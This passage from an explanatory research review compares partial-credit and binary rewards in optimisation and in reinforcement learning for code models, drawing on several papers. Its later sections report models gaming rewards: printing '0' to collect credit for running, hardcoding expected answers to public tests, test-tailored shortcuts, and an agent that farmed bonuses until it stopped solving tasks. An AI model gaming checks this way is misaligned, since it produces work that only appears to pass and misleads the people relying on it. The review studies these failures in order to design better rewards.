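| Needle | None | about 1.7 million |
| Trap | More points for more wrong bits | on the order of 10^26 |

The OneMax figure follows from a formula cited in *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2020), and the other two follow from results in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020). For this method, misleading credit is far worse than no credit. Needle's reward is binary, with every wrong string scoring zero, so the search wanders freely until it finds the target. On the trap, the search soon reaches the all-zeros string and then rejects every change except flipping all 20 bits at once, which has a probability of 1 in 20^20.

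Trap functions are deliberately designed so that all the partial credit is misleading, which is rarely true of real tasks. Qiao and Gallagher (2024) studied a more realistic version in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm*, with *m* blocks of *k* bits, where each block is a trap and the total score is the sum over the blocks. The credit within a block still leads away from the answer, but the total is a helpful guide across blocks because it rises whenever a block becomes exactly right.

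Their algorithm exploits this by starting with enough random strings that each correct block almost certainly appears in at least one of them. It then copies whole blocks from one string to another and keeps a copy only if the score improves. Ignoring constant factors, its running time is at most m³ × 2^k, compared with a bound of ln(m) × (mk)^k for the simple method. For ten blocks of four bits, these expressions equal 16,000 and about 6 million.

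The result depends on knowing which bits belong together. Qiao and Gallagher give an example with three blocks of three bits, where the algorithm wrongly treats the first two blocks as one unit. A string that starts 111 011 has one of those blocks exactly right. Replacing both with 000 000 raises the total score from 3 to 4, so the algorithm accepts the change and loses the correct block. A designer who gives credit for parts of a program or proof faces a similar risk if those parts don't match the way the task divides.

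Another way out of a trap is to ignore whether a score is high or low. The method that Weise and colleagues tested counts how often each score has come up and favours strings with rarer scores. Swapping the scores around doesn't change the counts, so helpful and misleading credit have the same effect on the search. In their experiments, the time to solve a trap grew roughly as n² ln n instead of n^n. However, the method was slower on OneMax, by a factor that grew in proportion to *n*, because it no longer used the helpful direction of the score. It also needs a small set of possible scores. If almost every output has its own score, the search becomes close to a random walk.

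### Survival of the flattest

A trap keeps the search from reaching the exact solution. With enough random error, a population can also lose a better solution it has already found. Biologists describe reward as height on a landscape, where a narrow peak is a solution that most small changes ruin and a flat peak is one that tolerates them.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested this with small computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors. Each of 40 ancestors gave rise to two populations under identical conditions, except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster copier won at low rates,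 but the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough. The slower programs occupied lower but flatter peaks, where mutations tended to do less harm.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, add that in two of the 12 pairs the losing program could copy itself more than ten times as fast without mutations. They explain that a strain's growth rate is its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that remain viable. Suppose nearly every offspring carries a mutation, and one mutation in ten is harmless in strain A but one in five in strain B. Strain B then has twice the share of viable offspring, so it outgrows strain A even if A copies 1.5 times as fast. By the same rule, the shortcut beats the exact program at an error rate of 5%, because 0.6 × 0.77 is more than 1 × 0.36.

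*Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* describes a model with one sharp high peak and one broad lower peak, in which the population moves abruptly to the broad peak as the mutation rate rises. Wilke and Adami report that a single slow-copying mutant on a flatter peak has some chance of taking over whenever the strain it founds would outgrow the established one. The mutant's own copying speed has little effect on that chance.

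The evidence from living things was weaker. In 2003, Wilke and Adami knew of no clear experimental demonstration in viruses, though they saw indirect signs, such as a genetic code that tolerates more errors than chance would explain. The simulations matter more for partial credit because they show the effect when experimenters control both the error rate and the reward.

### Which optimisers favour broad regions

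An optimiser favours robust solutions when it maximises average reward over random variations that it cannot shrink. Evolution strategies, for example, add random noise to a network's parameters to make many slightly different copies, score each copy, and move the parameters towards the noise that came with high scores. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that this maximises the average reward across the copies. In the version studied, the size of the noise is fixed, so the method can't settle on a solution that scores well only within a range of parameters much narrower than the spread of the copies.

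One experiment compared evolution strategies with a finite-difference method, which changes each parameter by a tiny amount to estimate the slope at a single point and then moves uphill. On a landscape where reward rises along a narrowing path, the finite-difference method reached the end. Evolution strategies with large noise stopped partway because, as the path narrowed, too many of their randomly perturbed copies fell off the sides. Plain gradient training can therefore reach an exact solution at the end of such a path when a noisy population can't.

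The result was reversed on another landscape, where reward rose towards a high region but small peaks interrupted the climb. The finite-difference method got stuck at the first peak. Evolution strategies with large noise reached the top, because each small peak had little effect on the cloud's average. With medium noise, they moved from peak to peak and got stuck at the last one. In these examples, therefore, plain gradient training does not inherently favour broad regions, but it can get caught in whichever region is nearest.

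In a third landscape, a ring of high reward around a hole, the large-noise cloud settled with its centre in the hole. The average copy did well, but the parameters at the centre, which a designer would normally use, had the lowest reward.

Lehman and colleagues also trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, and compared networks that earned about the same reward. When the parameters were randomly changed, networks from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance than those from a genetic algorithm or from TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The TRPO networks were more robust than those from the genetic algorithm even though TRPO doesn't perturb parameters, so random perturbation can't be the only source of robustness.

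The effect may not carry over to very large models. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the two methods converge as the number of parameters grows, which would leave little extra pressure towards robustness. The humanoid experiment doesn't settle this, because it didn't include a finite-difference method.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per step. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to hit a target exactly, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the better of two GRPO runs reached 32.5%. They also report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning, which they attribute to a distribution of solutions being harder to hack than a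 single one.

That explanation works if the shortcut needs precise parameter settings. If the shortcut is the more robust option, as in the example with 20 and 5 choices, averaging over perturbations favours it. However, evolution strategies perturb a model's parameters, while the errors in the example affect choices in the model's output. A program with few critical choices may still depend on finely tuned parameters.

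Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO follow an estimated gradient, but they also average over random variation, because the model samples its outputs. The chance of picking a wrong token plays the role of μ. Training can reduce this error rate, unlike the noise in evolution strategies that keep it fixed. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% raises the exact program's expected reward from 0.36 to 0.44, and the shortcut's only from 0.46 to 0.49. Below about 3.4%, the exact program has the higher expected reward.

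The model may not reach the point where the exact program gets more reward than the shortcut. Suppose it attempts the exact program in some outputs, with an error rate of 5%, and uses the shortcut in the others. The shortcut gets more reward on average, so updates tend to shift probability towards it even as they reduce errors. If the model has almost stopped attempting the exact program by the time its error rate is low enough to make the attempt worthwhile, nearly all rollout groups will contain only shortcuts, so training will have no exact program to reward in them.

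## Paying programs for each test they pass

Programming is convenient for studying whether partial credit leads a model to exact solutions, because running the tests already shows which ones each program passes. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests a program passes. It ranks exact solutions highest, so any trouble comes from how it ranks incorrect programs.

### One update with four failed programs

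Li and colleagues describe a problem in which a program receives a grid of whole numbers and must return, for each cell, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12345. For each cell, an efficient program multiplies the product of the cells before it by the product of the cells after it, taking remainders along the way to keep the numbers small. A model wrote a brute-force program that divided very large integers instead. It passed 84% of the tests and then ran out of time.

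Suppose the group contains three more programs, whose scores are invented for this example. The lowest-scoring one uses the efficient method but has a small bug.

| Program | Pass rate | Minus the mean (0.51) | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, times out | 0.84 | +0.33 | +1.62 | 0 |
| Second program | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Third program | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.54 | 0 |
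| Right algorithm, small bug | 0.30 | −0.21 | −1.03 | 0 |

The update makes the brute-force program more likely and the nearly correct one less likely. A binary reward would leave the model unchanged, which is better in this case.

Finding an exact solution only partly corrects this. If a fifth program passes every test, the mean rises to about 0.61. The exact program is then 0.39 above the mean, but the brute-force program is still 0.23 above it, so both are reinforced. With the binary reward, the exact program would be 0.8 above the mean and the other four 0.2 below.

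The scores in this example were chosen to make the pass rate misleading. If the brute-force program and the buggy one swapped scores, the update would push the model towards the right algorithm before it had solved the problem. How useful the pass rate is therefore depends on how often real groups resemble each version of the example.

### Binary and pass-rate rewards compared

Li and colleagues trained the same three models with each reward and kept all other settings fixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B reason at length before answering, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem. The 3,521 training problems and 403 more recent test problems came from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, two collections of programming problems. Most runs used GRPO, but one pair used RLOO, which compares each program's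 reward with the mean of the other 15 and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and method | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

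The pass-rate reward made little difference to pass@1 except on Qwen3-4B, where pass@1 was about 2 points lower. Pass@16 was also about 2 points lower in all four comparisons.

These gaps correspond to only a few problems. In the first comparison, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the binary-reward model solved 15 of the 403 test problems that the pass-rate model missed, and the pass-rate model solved 8 that the binary-reward model missed. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. All four comparisons favor the binary reward, but they share a test set, so they are not independent. The results are therefore good evidence that the pass rate brought no lasting benefit, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

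The pass-rate model and the binary-reward model had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems, and the 97 exceptions split almost evenly between them, 52 to 45. This suggests that partial credit did not help where the binary reward gives no signal. If it had, the pass-rate model should have learned to solve a set of training problems that the binary-reward model could not.

The pass-rate reward did speed up early training. Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model's pass@1 at first rose faster with it than with the binary reward, but the binary run later caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs when few programs pass every test. In the four-program group, this division multiplies every advantage by about five.

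Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *Magistral*, a paper on reasoning models from the company Mistral. They trained a larger model, with 24 billion parameters, for 250 steps with each reward. With the pass-rate reward, they discarded about a third as much data, because fewer groups had identical scores, but the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. Its answers also grew longer more slowly, and elsewhere in the report longer answers are associated with higher rewards. They suspect that partial credit encourages incorrect solutions and makes the reward too sensitive to minor differences between programs.

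*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports the opposite result. A model trained on the pass rate scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench, and one trained on an all-or-nothing reward scored 59.2. However, these runs lasted only 100 steps, so the difference may be an early lead like the one that disappeared in Li and colleagues' longer runs. *Klear-Reasoner* also cites the higher average reward during training as evidence for using the pass rate. But a program's pass rate is never lower than its all-or-nothing reward, so the average would be higher even if both models wrote the same programs.

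Li and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the pass-rate reward, both on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512, and reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as the binary reward alone. So switching to the binary reward seems to have avoided the loss on pass@16, but the early lead didn't last. The result might differ for families of problems that a model initially can't solve at all, where other researchers have used a similar warm-up. Li and colleagues didn't tune the training settings separately for each reward, so tuning might improve either variant somewhat.

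### Whether the updates point towards an exact solution

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that a problem's tests tend to pass or fail together and so make the pass rate almost binary. The model was getting plenty of graded feedback. Among the groups whose scores weren't all equal, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the individual scores lay strictly between 0 and 1.

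They then tested whether this feedback moved the model in a useful direction:

1. They took a model from early in a pass-rate run and selected problems where none of the 16 sampled programs was exact.
2. They used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write a reference program that passed every test. This worked for 392 problems.
3. They made one small GRPO update, using the pass-rate advantages of the 16 failed programs.
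4. They measured how much the update changed the log-probability that the model would write the reference program.

The change was close to zero. Adding a reworded copy of the reference program to the group, with a reward of 1, made the reference noticeably more likely under either reward.

They also applied the update one program at a time for 20 randomly chosen problems. Within many groups, updating on some programs made the reference more likely and updating on others made it less likely, which cancelled out much of the effect.

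The comparison favors the reworded copy, since training on a near-copy of a program is bound to make that program more likely. The reference was also written by a different model and is only one of many possible exact solutions, so an update could move the model towards another exact solution without affecting this measurement. The test covers a single small step, so it can't show the combined effect of hundreds of such steps.

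Li and colleagues then used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge. It compared each failed program with the reference and picked a reason for the failure. They grouped these reasons into helpful ones, where the program was close to the reference and a small fix might be enough, and harmful ones. The harmful group covered programs that used a different core algorithm, were too slow, or relied on shortcuts tailored to the tests. (An extreme form of the last is printing memorised answers, which the developers of another model tried to prevent by rewarding only programs that passed every sampled test, according to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*.)

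Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one, as in the four-program example. In the rest, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests, so the pass rate has some use as a guide but is unreliable.

For 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. This condition is fairly easy to meet in a group of 16, and the count doesn't measure how large the conflicting updates were.

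Both figures depend on an AI judge's labels. The judge's original instructions included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced those labels. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other instructions and a second judge, GPT-5.4. The share of problems where a harmful program ranked first stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share with conflicting advantages ranged from 21.5% to 41.9%, well below the original figure. The first finding is therefore much more robust than the second.

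A related experiment shows that rewarding brute-force programs produces more of them. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) kept the reward all-or-nothing but varied which tests counted. In the loosest version, a program only had to pass the tests with inputs shorter than 100, which a slow program can often do. In the strictest, it had to pass every test. They trained a separate copy of the same model with each version and evaluated every copy on full test suites.

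On hard problems, the models trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that exceeded the time or memory limit than those trained with looser rewards, but more that gave wrong answers or crashed. The share of problems solved hardly changed. The trade-off appeared on hard problems for a model with 32 billion parameters and already on medium ones for a model with 7 billion, so it seems to arise near the limit of what a model can do.

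Zheng and colleagues reran the programs that had exceeded the limits, allowing 100 times as much time, and between 16% and 40% of them passed every test. Li and colleagues' judge would therefore label some programs harmful for being too slow even though they solve the problem. Still, a reward that accepts slow programs doesn't train the model to find faster algorithms.

### How easy tests come to dominate

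In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for partial credit. They agree that the raw pass rate can be a worse reward than a binary one, but attribute this to how it weights the tests. Their method, VeRPO, changes the weights and adds a separate reward for passing the whole test suite.

Most test suites contain many tests that the model already passes. For each test, Wang and colleagues measured ρ, the share of the model's programs that passed it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a programming dataset (unrelated to the shaping method of the same name), Qwen3-8B had a ρ of at least 80% on more than 90% of the tests before training. The figures for two other datasets were 58% and 57%. As training went on, tests of medium difficulty became easy too, so easy tests made up even more of the suites.

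To see what this does to an update, give each test j a weight w_j and let a program's reward be the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. For a problem with K tests, the pass rate is the special case where all the weights equal 1/K. If p_ij is 1 when program i passes test j, and the group has M programs, the group mean is

mean reward = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_j w_j p_ij

Swapping the order of the two sums gives

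mean reward = Σ_j w_j × (1/M) Σ_i p_ij = Σ_j w_j ρ_j

Each test therefore raises the mean by its weight times its pass rate. If N(ρ) describes how many tests there are at each level of difficulty and w̄(ρ) is their average weight, the same sum is

mean reward = ∫ w̄(ρ) ρ N(ρ) dρ

When most tests are easy, N(ρ) is largest where ρ is close to 1, so easy tests account for most of the mean. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias because it comes from the number of easy tests.

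Suppose 90% of the programs in a group pass each of a problem's 90 easy tests, and 10% pass each of its 10 hard tests. The mean pass rate is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, nearly all of it from the easy tests. Program A passes every easy test and no hard ones, so it scores 0.90 and training reinforces it. Program B passes 60 easy tests and half the hard ones. It scores 0.65, so training makes it less likely, even though 90% of the group fails each hard test it passes.

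Wang and colleagues emphasise how much easy tests raise the mean, but a high mean isn't enough to cause the bias. Subtracting the mean from a program's reward gives

advantage = Σ_j w_j (p_j − ρ_j)

where p_j is 1 if this program passes test j. A test that every program passes has p_j = ρ_j = 1, so it cancels out, however many such tests there are. The bias comes from easy tests that a few programs fail. It is especially strong when the same programs fail many of them at once, for instance because they crash.

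In the 90-and-10 example, a tenth of the programs might fail all the easy tests while the rest pass them all. The easy tests would then give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.27, and the hard tests would contribute at most 0.03. Even if programs pass or fail each test independently, the easy tests contribute three times as much spread as the hard ones. Most of the update therefore trains the model to avoid mistakes it already rarely makes.

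### Giving hard tests more weight

Giving hard tests more weight does not fix the problem in this example. Wang and colleagues weight each test by exp(−αρ), with α = 2, which makes a hard test count about five times as much as an easy one. But there are nine times as many easy tests, so program A still scores higher.

VeRPO therefore also divides each weight by the approximate number of tests with a similar pass rate:

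w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N̂(ρ_j) + δ)

N̂(ρ_j) = Σ_i exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_i)² / 2σ²)

Here i runs over all the tests. A test with the same pass rate as test j adds 1 to N̂, and one with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The bandwidth σ sets how close two pass rates have to be to count as similar, and δ is a small number that keeps the division stable. In the example, N̂ is about 90 for an easy test and 10 for a hard one.

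| Weights | Program A (90 easy, 0 hard) | Program B (60 easy, 5 hard) | Group mean | Program above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (pass rate) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.82 | A |
| By difficulty | 14.9 | 14.0 | 14.2 | A |
| By difficulty, corrected for number | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.23 | B |

The correction also helps in the earlier group of 16 programs for finding a list's second-largest value. When the reward was the pass rate, the one program that first removes repeats received only 18% of the upward push. With VeRPO's weights, it receives about 79%, and training makes the ten sort-only programs less likely.

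But the remaining 21% now goes to the five programs that always return "none", which were far below the mean under the pass rate. They happen to pass the one test in which all the numbers are equal, which every other program in the group fails. Because the correction counts that test as valuable, they end up slightly above the mean.

Any scheme that gives more weight to rarely passed tests runs this risk, because a program can pass such a test by luck. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, 100 easy tests together are worth 0.15 and one hard test is worth 0.67. A program that passed only the hard test would score higher than one that passed all the others.

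*MiMo* (2025), a report on a language model with 7 billion parameters from Xiaomi, had already proposed a simpler way to weight tests by difficulty. It borrows from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest in which entrants earn points for subtasks. The developers ran several models on each problem, measured how often their programs passed each test, and grouped the tests into difficulty levels. Each level carries a fixed number of points, which the developers tried awarding in two ways:

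- **Strict scheme:** a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.
- **Soft scheme:** each level's points are divided equally among its tests, and a program earns the share for every test it passes.

Suppose the 90 easy tests and the 10 hard tests are each worth half the points. Under the soft scheme, program A earns 0.50 and program B earns 0.58. Under the strict scheme, A still earns 0.50 but B earns nothing because it fails some easy tests. A program that passes one hard test by luck also earns nothing, but so does a program with a good algorithm and a bug that affects one easy test.

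The soft scheme already limits cardinality bias, because adding more easy tests doesn't increase the points for the easy level. VeRPO's correction works in a similar way but updates the difficulty estimates from the programs the model is currently writing. A chart in *MiMo* compares both schemes with an ordinary reward, but the text gives no scores. Li and colleagues based their reweighted reward on *MiMo* but call it an approximation, because key details of the original are not public.

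No choice of weights can solve the whole problem. If one program passes every test that another passes, it scores at least as high under any nonnegative weights. A program with the right algorithm and a bug that crashes it on every input scores zero whatever the weights, even if fixing the bug takes one character.

Weighting the tests may also only reduce the conflict in the four-program group. Suppose the tests that the brute-force program passes form one level and the ones it fails form another, each worth half the points. The brute-force program then scores 0.50. If the other three programs do equally well on both levels, they keep their scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, and the mean falls to about 0.43. The brute-force program's lead over the mean shrinks from 0.33 to about 0.08, but the program with the small bug is still below the mean, so training still makes that program less likely.

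### Adding a reward for the complete solution

VeRPO's other component is a binary reward for passing the whole test suite, which acts as an anchor to the exact goal. VeRPO works out one advantage from this reward and another from the weighted tests, and adds them:

advantage = outcome advantage + β × test advantage

Wang and colleagues set β to 1. They also trained models that could make up to four attempts at a problem and see the test results after each one. The outcome reward shrank by 5% with each attempt, so solutions found in fewer attempts got a slightly larger reward.

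The anchor makes settling for partial credit less attractive. Suppose a model can either write a brute-force program that reliably gets a pass rate of 0.84, or try for an exact program and earn nothing if it fails. If the pass rate is the only reward, trying for the exact program has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 84% of the time. With the anchor, an exact first attempt earns 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, so the threshold falls to about 43%.

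But if no program in the group is exact, all the outcome rewards are zero, so the anchor has no effect and the update depends entirely on partial credit. Li and colleagues found that the pass rate barely moved the model towards the reference in these groups.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems and tested it on several benchmarks. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO's pass@1 was on average 1.26 points higher than that of GRPO with a binary reward. With up to four attempts, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, where the score rose from 31.61 to 40.44. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average gain was 3.53 points. VeRPO's extra computation took less than 0.02% of the training time.

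They also tested the parts separately, with up to four attempts. The scores below are pass@1, and the last column averages the three benchmarks shown and two easier ones.

| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 | 51.5 |
| Anchor alone | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 | 52.5 |
| Raw pass rate | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 | 50.7 |
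| Raw pass rate and anchor | 44.34 | 32.00 | 35.75 | 53.1 |
| Difficulty weights | 41.55 | 30.28 | 35.23 | 51.7 |
| Difficulty weights and anchor | 43.15 | 30.57 | 35.11 | 52.0 |
| VeRPO weights | 45.18 | 31.14 | 37.62 | 53.7 |
| VeRPO weights and anchor | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 | 55.0 |

The anchor is a binary reward, but using it alone scored about 3 points higher on Codeforces than standard GRPO. This gain, which involves no partial credit, is about a third of VeRPO's total gain there. The likely reasons are that VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and gives less reward to solutions that take more attempts. The anchor alone is therefore a fairer baseline than standard GRPO for judging partial credit. Adding the raw pass rate to the anchor raised the average by about half a point, while adding VeRPO's weighted tests instead raised it by about 2.4 points.

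The paper makes the simpler rewards sound worse than its results show. Used alone, the raw pass rate scored slightly higher than standard GRPO on BigCodeBench-Hard, and the difficulty weights scored 3.6 points higher on Codeforces, though the paper states that both fall below standard GRPO, especially on the three harder benchmarks. Adding the anchor to the raw pass rate raised scores on every benchmark. Adding it to the difficulty weights lowered the Codeforces score from 35.23 to 35.11, although the paper states that the anchor improves both rewards. The raw pass rate with the anchor beat standard GRPO on all five benchmarks, so the uncorrected pass rate isn't always harmful.

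VeRPO also reduced the share of groups that gave no signal because all their programs scored the same. This share was 60–70% under the binary reward but stayed below 25% for most of training under VeRPO. Rewarding the raw pass rate also cut the share substantially, yet that method still finished below standard GRPO on average. Having more groups that give a signal therefore can't by itself explain VeRPO's gain.

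### Where the two studies differ

The two papers largely agree about the raw pass rate, since neither found that it reliably beats the binary reward when used alone. They also agree to some extent about difficulty weights. Li and colleagues' version gave harder tests more weight but did not correct for the number of tests at each difficulty level. Its closest counterpart in Wang and colleagues' table is the row with difficulty weights alone, which averaged 51.7, compared with 51.5 for standard GRPO.

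The two teams disagree about whether better weights can solve the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that something more fundamental than reward density or test weighting limits performance. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against this, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

The most important difference is probably the number of attempts. Li and colleagues' models wrote one program per problem, while Wang and colleagues allowed up to four when they tested the separate parts. When a model makes several attempts, the anchor assigns the same advantage to all of them, so a poor first attempt gets credit if a later one succeeds. Partial credit for the tests each attempt passes also shows which attempts were better. This extra use may be why VeRPO's average gain was 3.12 points with several attempts and only 1.26 with one.

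The studies also used different metrics. Li and colleagues found the clearest losses on pass@16, but Wang and colleagues report only pass@1. A reward can raise pass@1 by making the model more consistent on problems it already solves sometimes, without helping it solve new ones. If VeRPO's advantage disappeared at pass@16, VeRPO would be much less useful for problems the model almost never solves.

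The missing experiment would compare four rewards in Li and colleagues' setting, with one attempt per problem: the binary reward, the anchor alone, the anchor with the raw pass rate, and the anchor with VeRPO's weights. Each reward would need several runs, long enough for an early lead to fade, with results for both pass@1 and pass@16. Repeating the reference-program test with VeRPO's weights on groups with no exact solution would show whether those weights move the model towards an exact program when partial credit is its only signal.

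## Programs that collect the credit without solving the task

Programs that fail every test all get the same pass rate, zero. Most early programs for hard problems fail every test, so some designers also give credit for earlier steps, such as compiling, running without an error or printing something. Every exact solution completes these steps, but a program unrelated to the problem can complete them too.

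### Credit for running without an error

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained small models to write programs in less common languages such as Lua, R and Fortran. Their standard reward was binary. In two additional runs, which trained Qwen3-4B on Lua, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but produced a wrong answer. The scores below are pass@1.

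| Reward | Held-out Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

During training, the models' reward from partial credit rose faster than their reward from exact solutions. They often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that always printed "0".

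This evidence comes from two runs of one small model, and the paper gives only one binary result for the 105 held-out Codeforces problems. The gap on LiveCodeBench is weak evidence, because two repeats of the binary run scored 19.9% and 21.6%. But the gap on Codeforces is 9 to 11 points, and the fixed-output programs may explain it.

Printing "0" almost always scores at least 0.2. A real attempt scores 1 if it is exact, 0.2 if it runs but is wrong, and 0 if it crashes or times out. Every extra line of code is another chance to crash. Compared with printing "0", an exact solution gains 0.8 and a crash loses 0.2, so real attempts score higher on average only if crashes are less than four times as common as exact solutions. A model that solves 5% of the problems in an unfamiliar language and crashes on 30% scores higher by printing "0". If failed attempts always kept the 0.2, trying to solve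 the problem would never lower the score.

Making the partial credit smaller helps less than one might expect. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues sampled programs in groups of 32 and calculated each program's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all 32 programs fail, but 24 run to the end and 8 crash, the 24 get an advantage of +0.58 and the 8 get −1.73, whether the credit is 0.2 or 0.002. The size of the credit matters once the group contains an exact program. If one of the 24 is exact, a credit of 0.2 leaves the other 23 slightly above the mean, while a credit of 0.02 puts them below it.

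The partial credit may not have been necessary either. With the binary reward, models began to learn from a starting accuracy as low as 0.09%. Each training step used four problems and 128 programs, so about one step in nine would contain an exact solution at that rate. For the two hardest languages, OCaml and Fortran, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues added programming tips to the prompt to raise the model's starting accuracy above zero, without changing the reward.

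They also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which the models can see. The models were very likely to exploit this reward too, by writing the expected answers directly into their programs.

### A ladder of partial credit

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) designed a reward with more levels of partial credit for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. T is the number of tests, and k is the number the program passes.

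| What the program does | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Contains a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

They had good reason to look beyond the pass rate. When they tested other models, about a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, and a frequent mistake was to compute a value without printing it. Fixing that mistake may take only one line, but under both the pass rate and the binary reward, such a program scores zero, the same as one with a syntax error.

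But the ladder also gives a functional reward of 0.6 to a program that only prints "0". The total reward was 60% functional reward and 40% security score, which came from a tool that looks for risky code. Printing "0" involves nothing risky, so the program gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, compared with 1 for a secure exact solution. Moving from a syntax error to the fixed output raises the functional reward by 0.6, and moving from there to an exact solution adds only 0.4. Before reinforcement learning, 11 of the model's 20 test programs had syntax errors and none passed any test, so it had much more to gain from printing a constant than from trying to solve the problem.

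The study tested each version of the model on 20 problems. The best version, which continued from an earlier reinforcement learning run, wrote valid syntax for 12 problems, compared with 9 for the model before reinforcement learning. The best version also passed at least one test on one problem, while the other versions passed none. Two other versions trained with reinforcement learning wrote valid syntax for only 3 and 5 problems. Sijwali and Saha call the results a pilot and list a comparison with a binary reward among the experiments still needed.

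The reported mean total rewards can't come from the ladder. They are 0.41 for the best version and 0.40 for the rest, but if 45% of the programs have valid syntax and all are secure, the mean under the ladder would be at least 0.45. The reported means would fit a functional reward equal to the pass rate, and by that measure the versions hardly differ.

Sijwali and Saha's work-in-progress follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)* (2026), used 100 problems. A model trained first with a binary reward and then with partial credit produced valid syntax for 63% of the problems and passed at least one test on 9%. Training with partial credit from the start produced valid syntax for only 27%, and the binary reward alone left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. It is surprising that partial credit worked best after binary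 training, because it is meant to get learning started.

The ladder rewards valid syntax directly, and a program can pass a single test by luck. The program that always returns "none" for the second-largest value, for example, passes one test in ten. Neither valid syntax nor a single passed test shows whether the model came closer to writing exact solutions.

### Bonuses for testing and editing

A Stanford student project showed a similar failure in a task with many steps. The students trained a tiny network, with about 7,000 parameters, to direct a language model that repaired faulty Python programs. At each step, the network chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a new test, running the tests or stopping. The basic reward was 1 for stopping when all the visible tests passed. A second version added eight hand-made bonuses and penalties, including +0.05 for each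 valid new test and the same for each drop of one in the number of failing tests.

The network solved about 74% of the held-out problems with the basic reward. With the bonuses, all five runs ended at 0%, although four had reached 80–90% early in training. By the end, the network ran the tests on 31% of its steps and stopped on only 4%. Its attempts lasted 14.5 steps on average, out of a maximum of 20.

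The bonuses rewarded a drop in the number of failing tests but included no matching penalty for a rise. The same kind of flaw made the bicycle ride in circles. The students didn't establish which bonus caused the collapse, but it still happened when they limited one of them. Their result covers one set of bonuses and 29 test problems. The basic reward wasn't very successful either, since the language model solved 79% of the problems with a single call and no network directing it.

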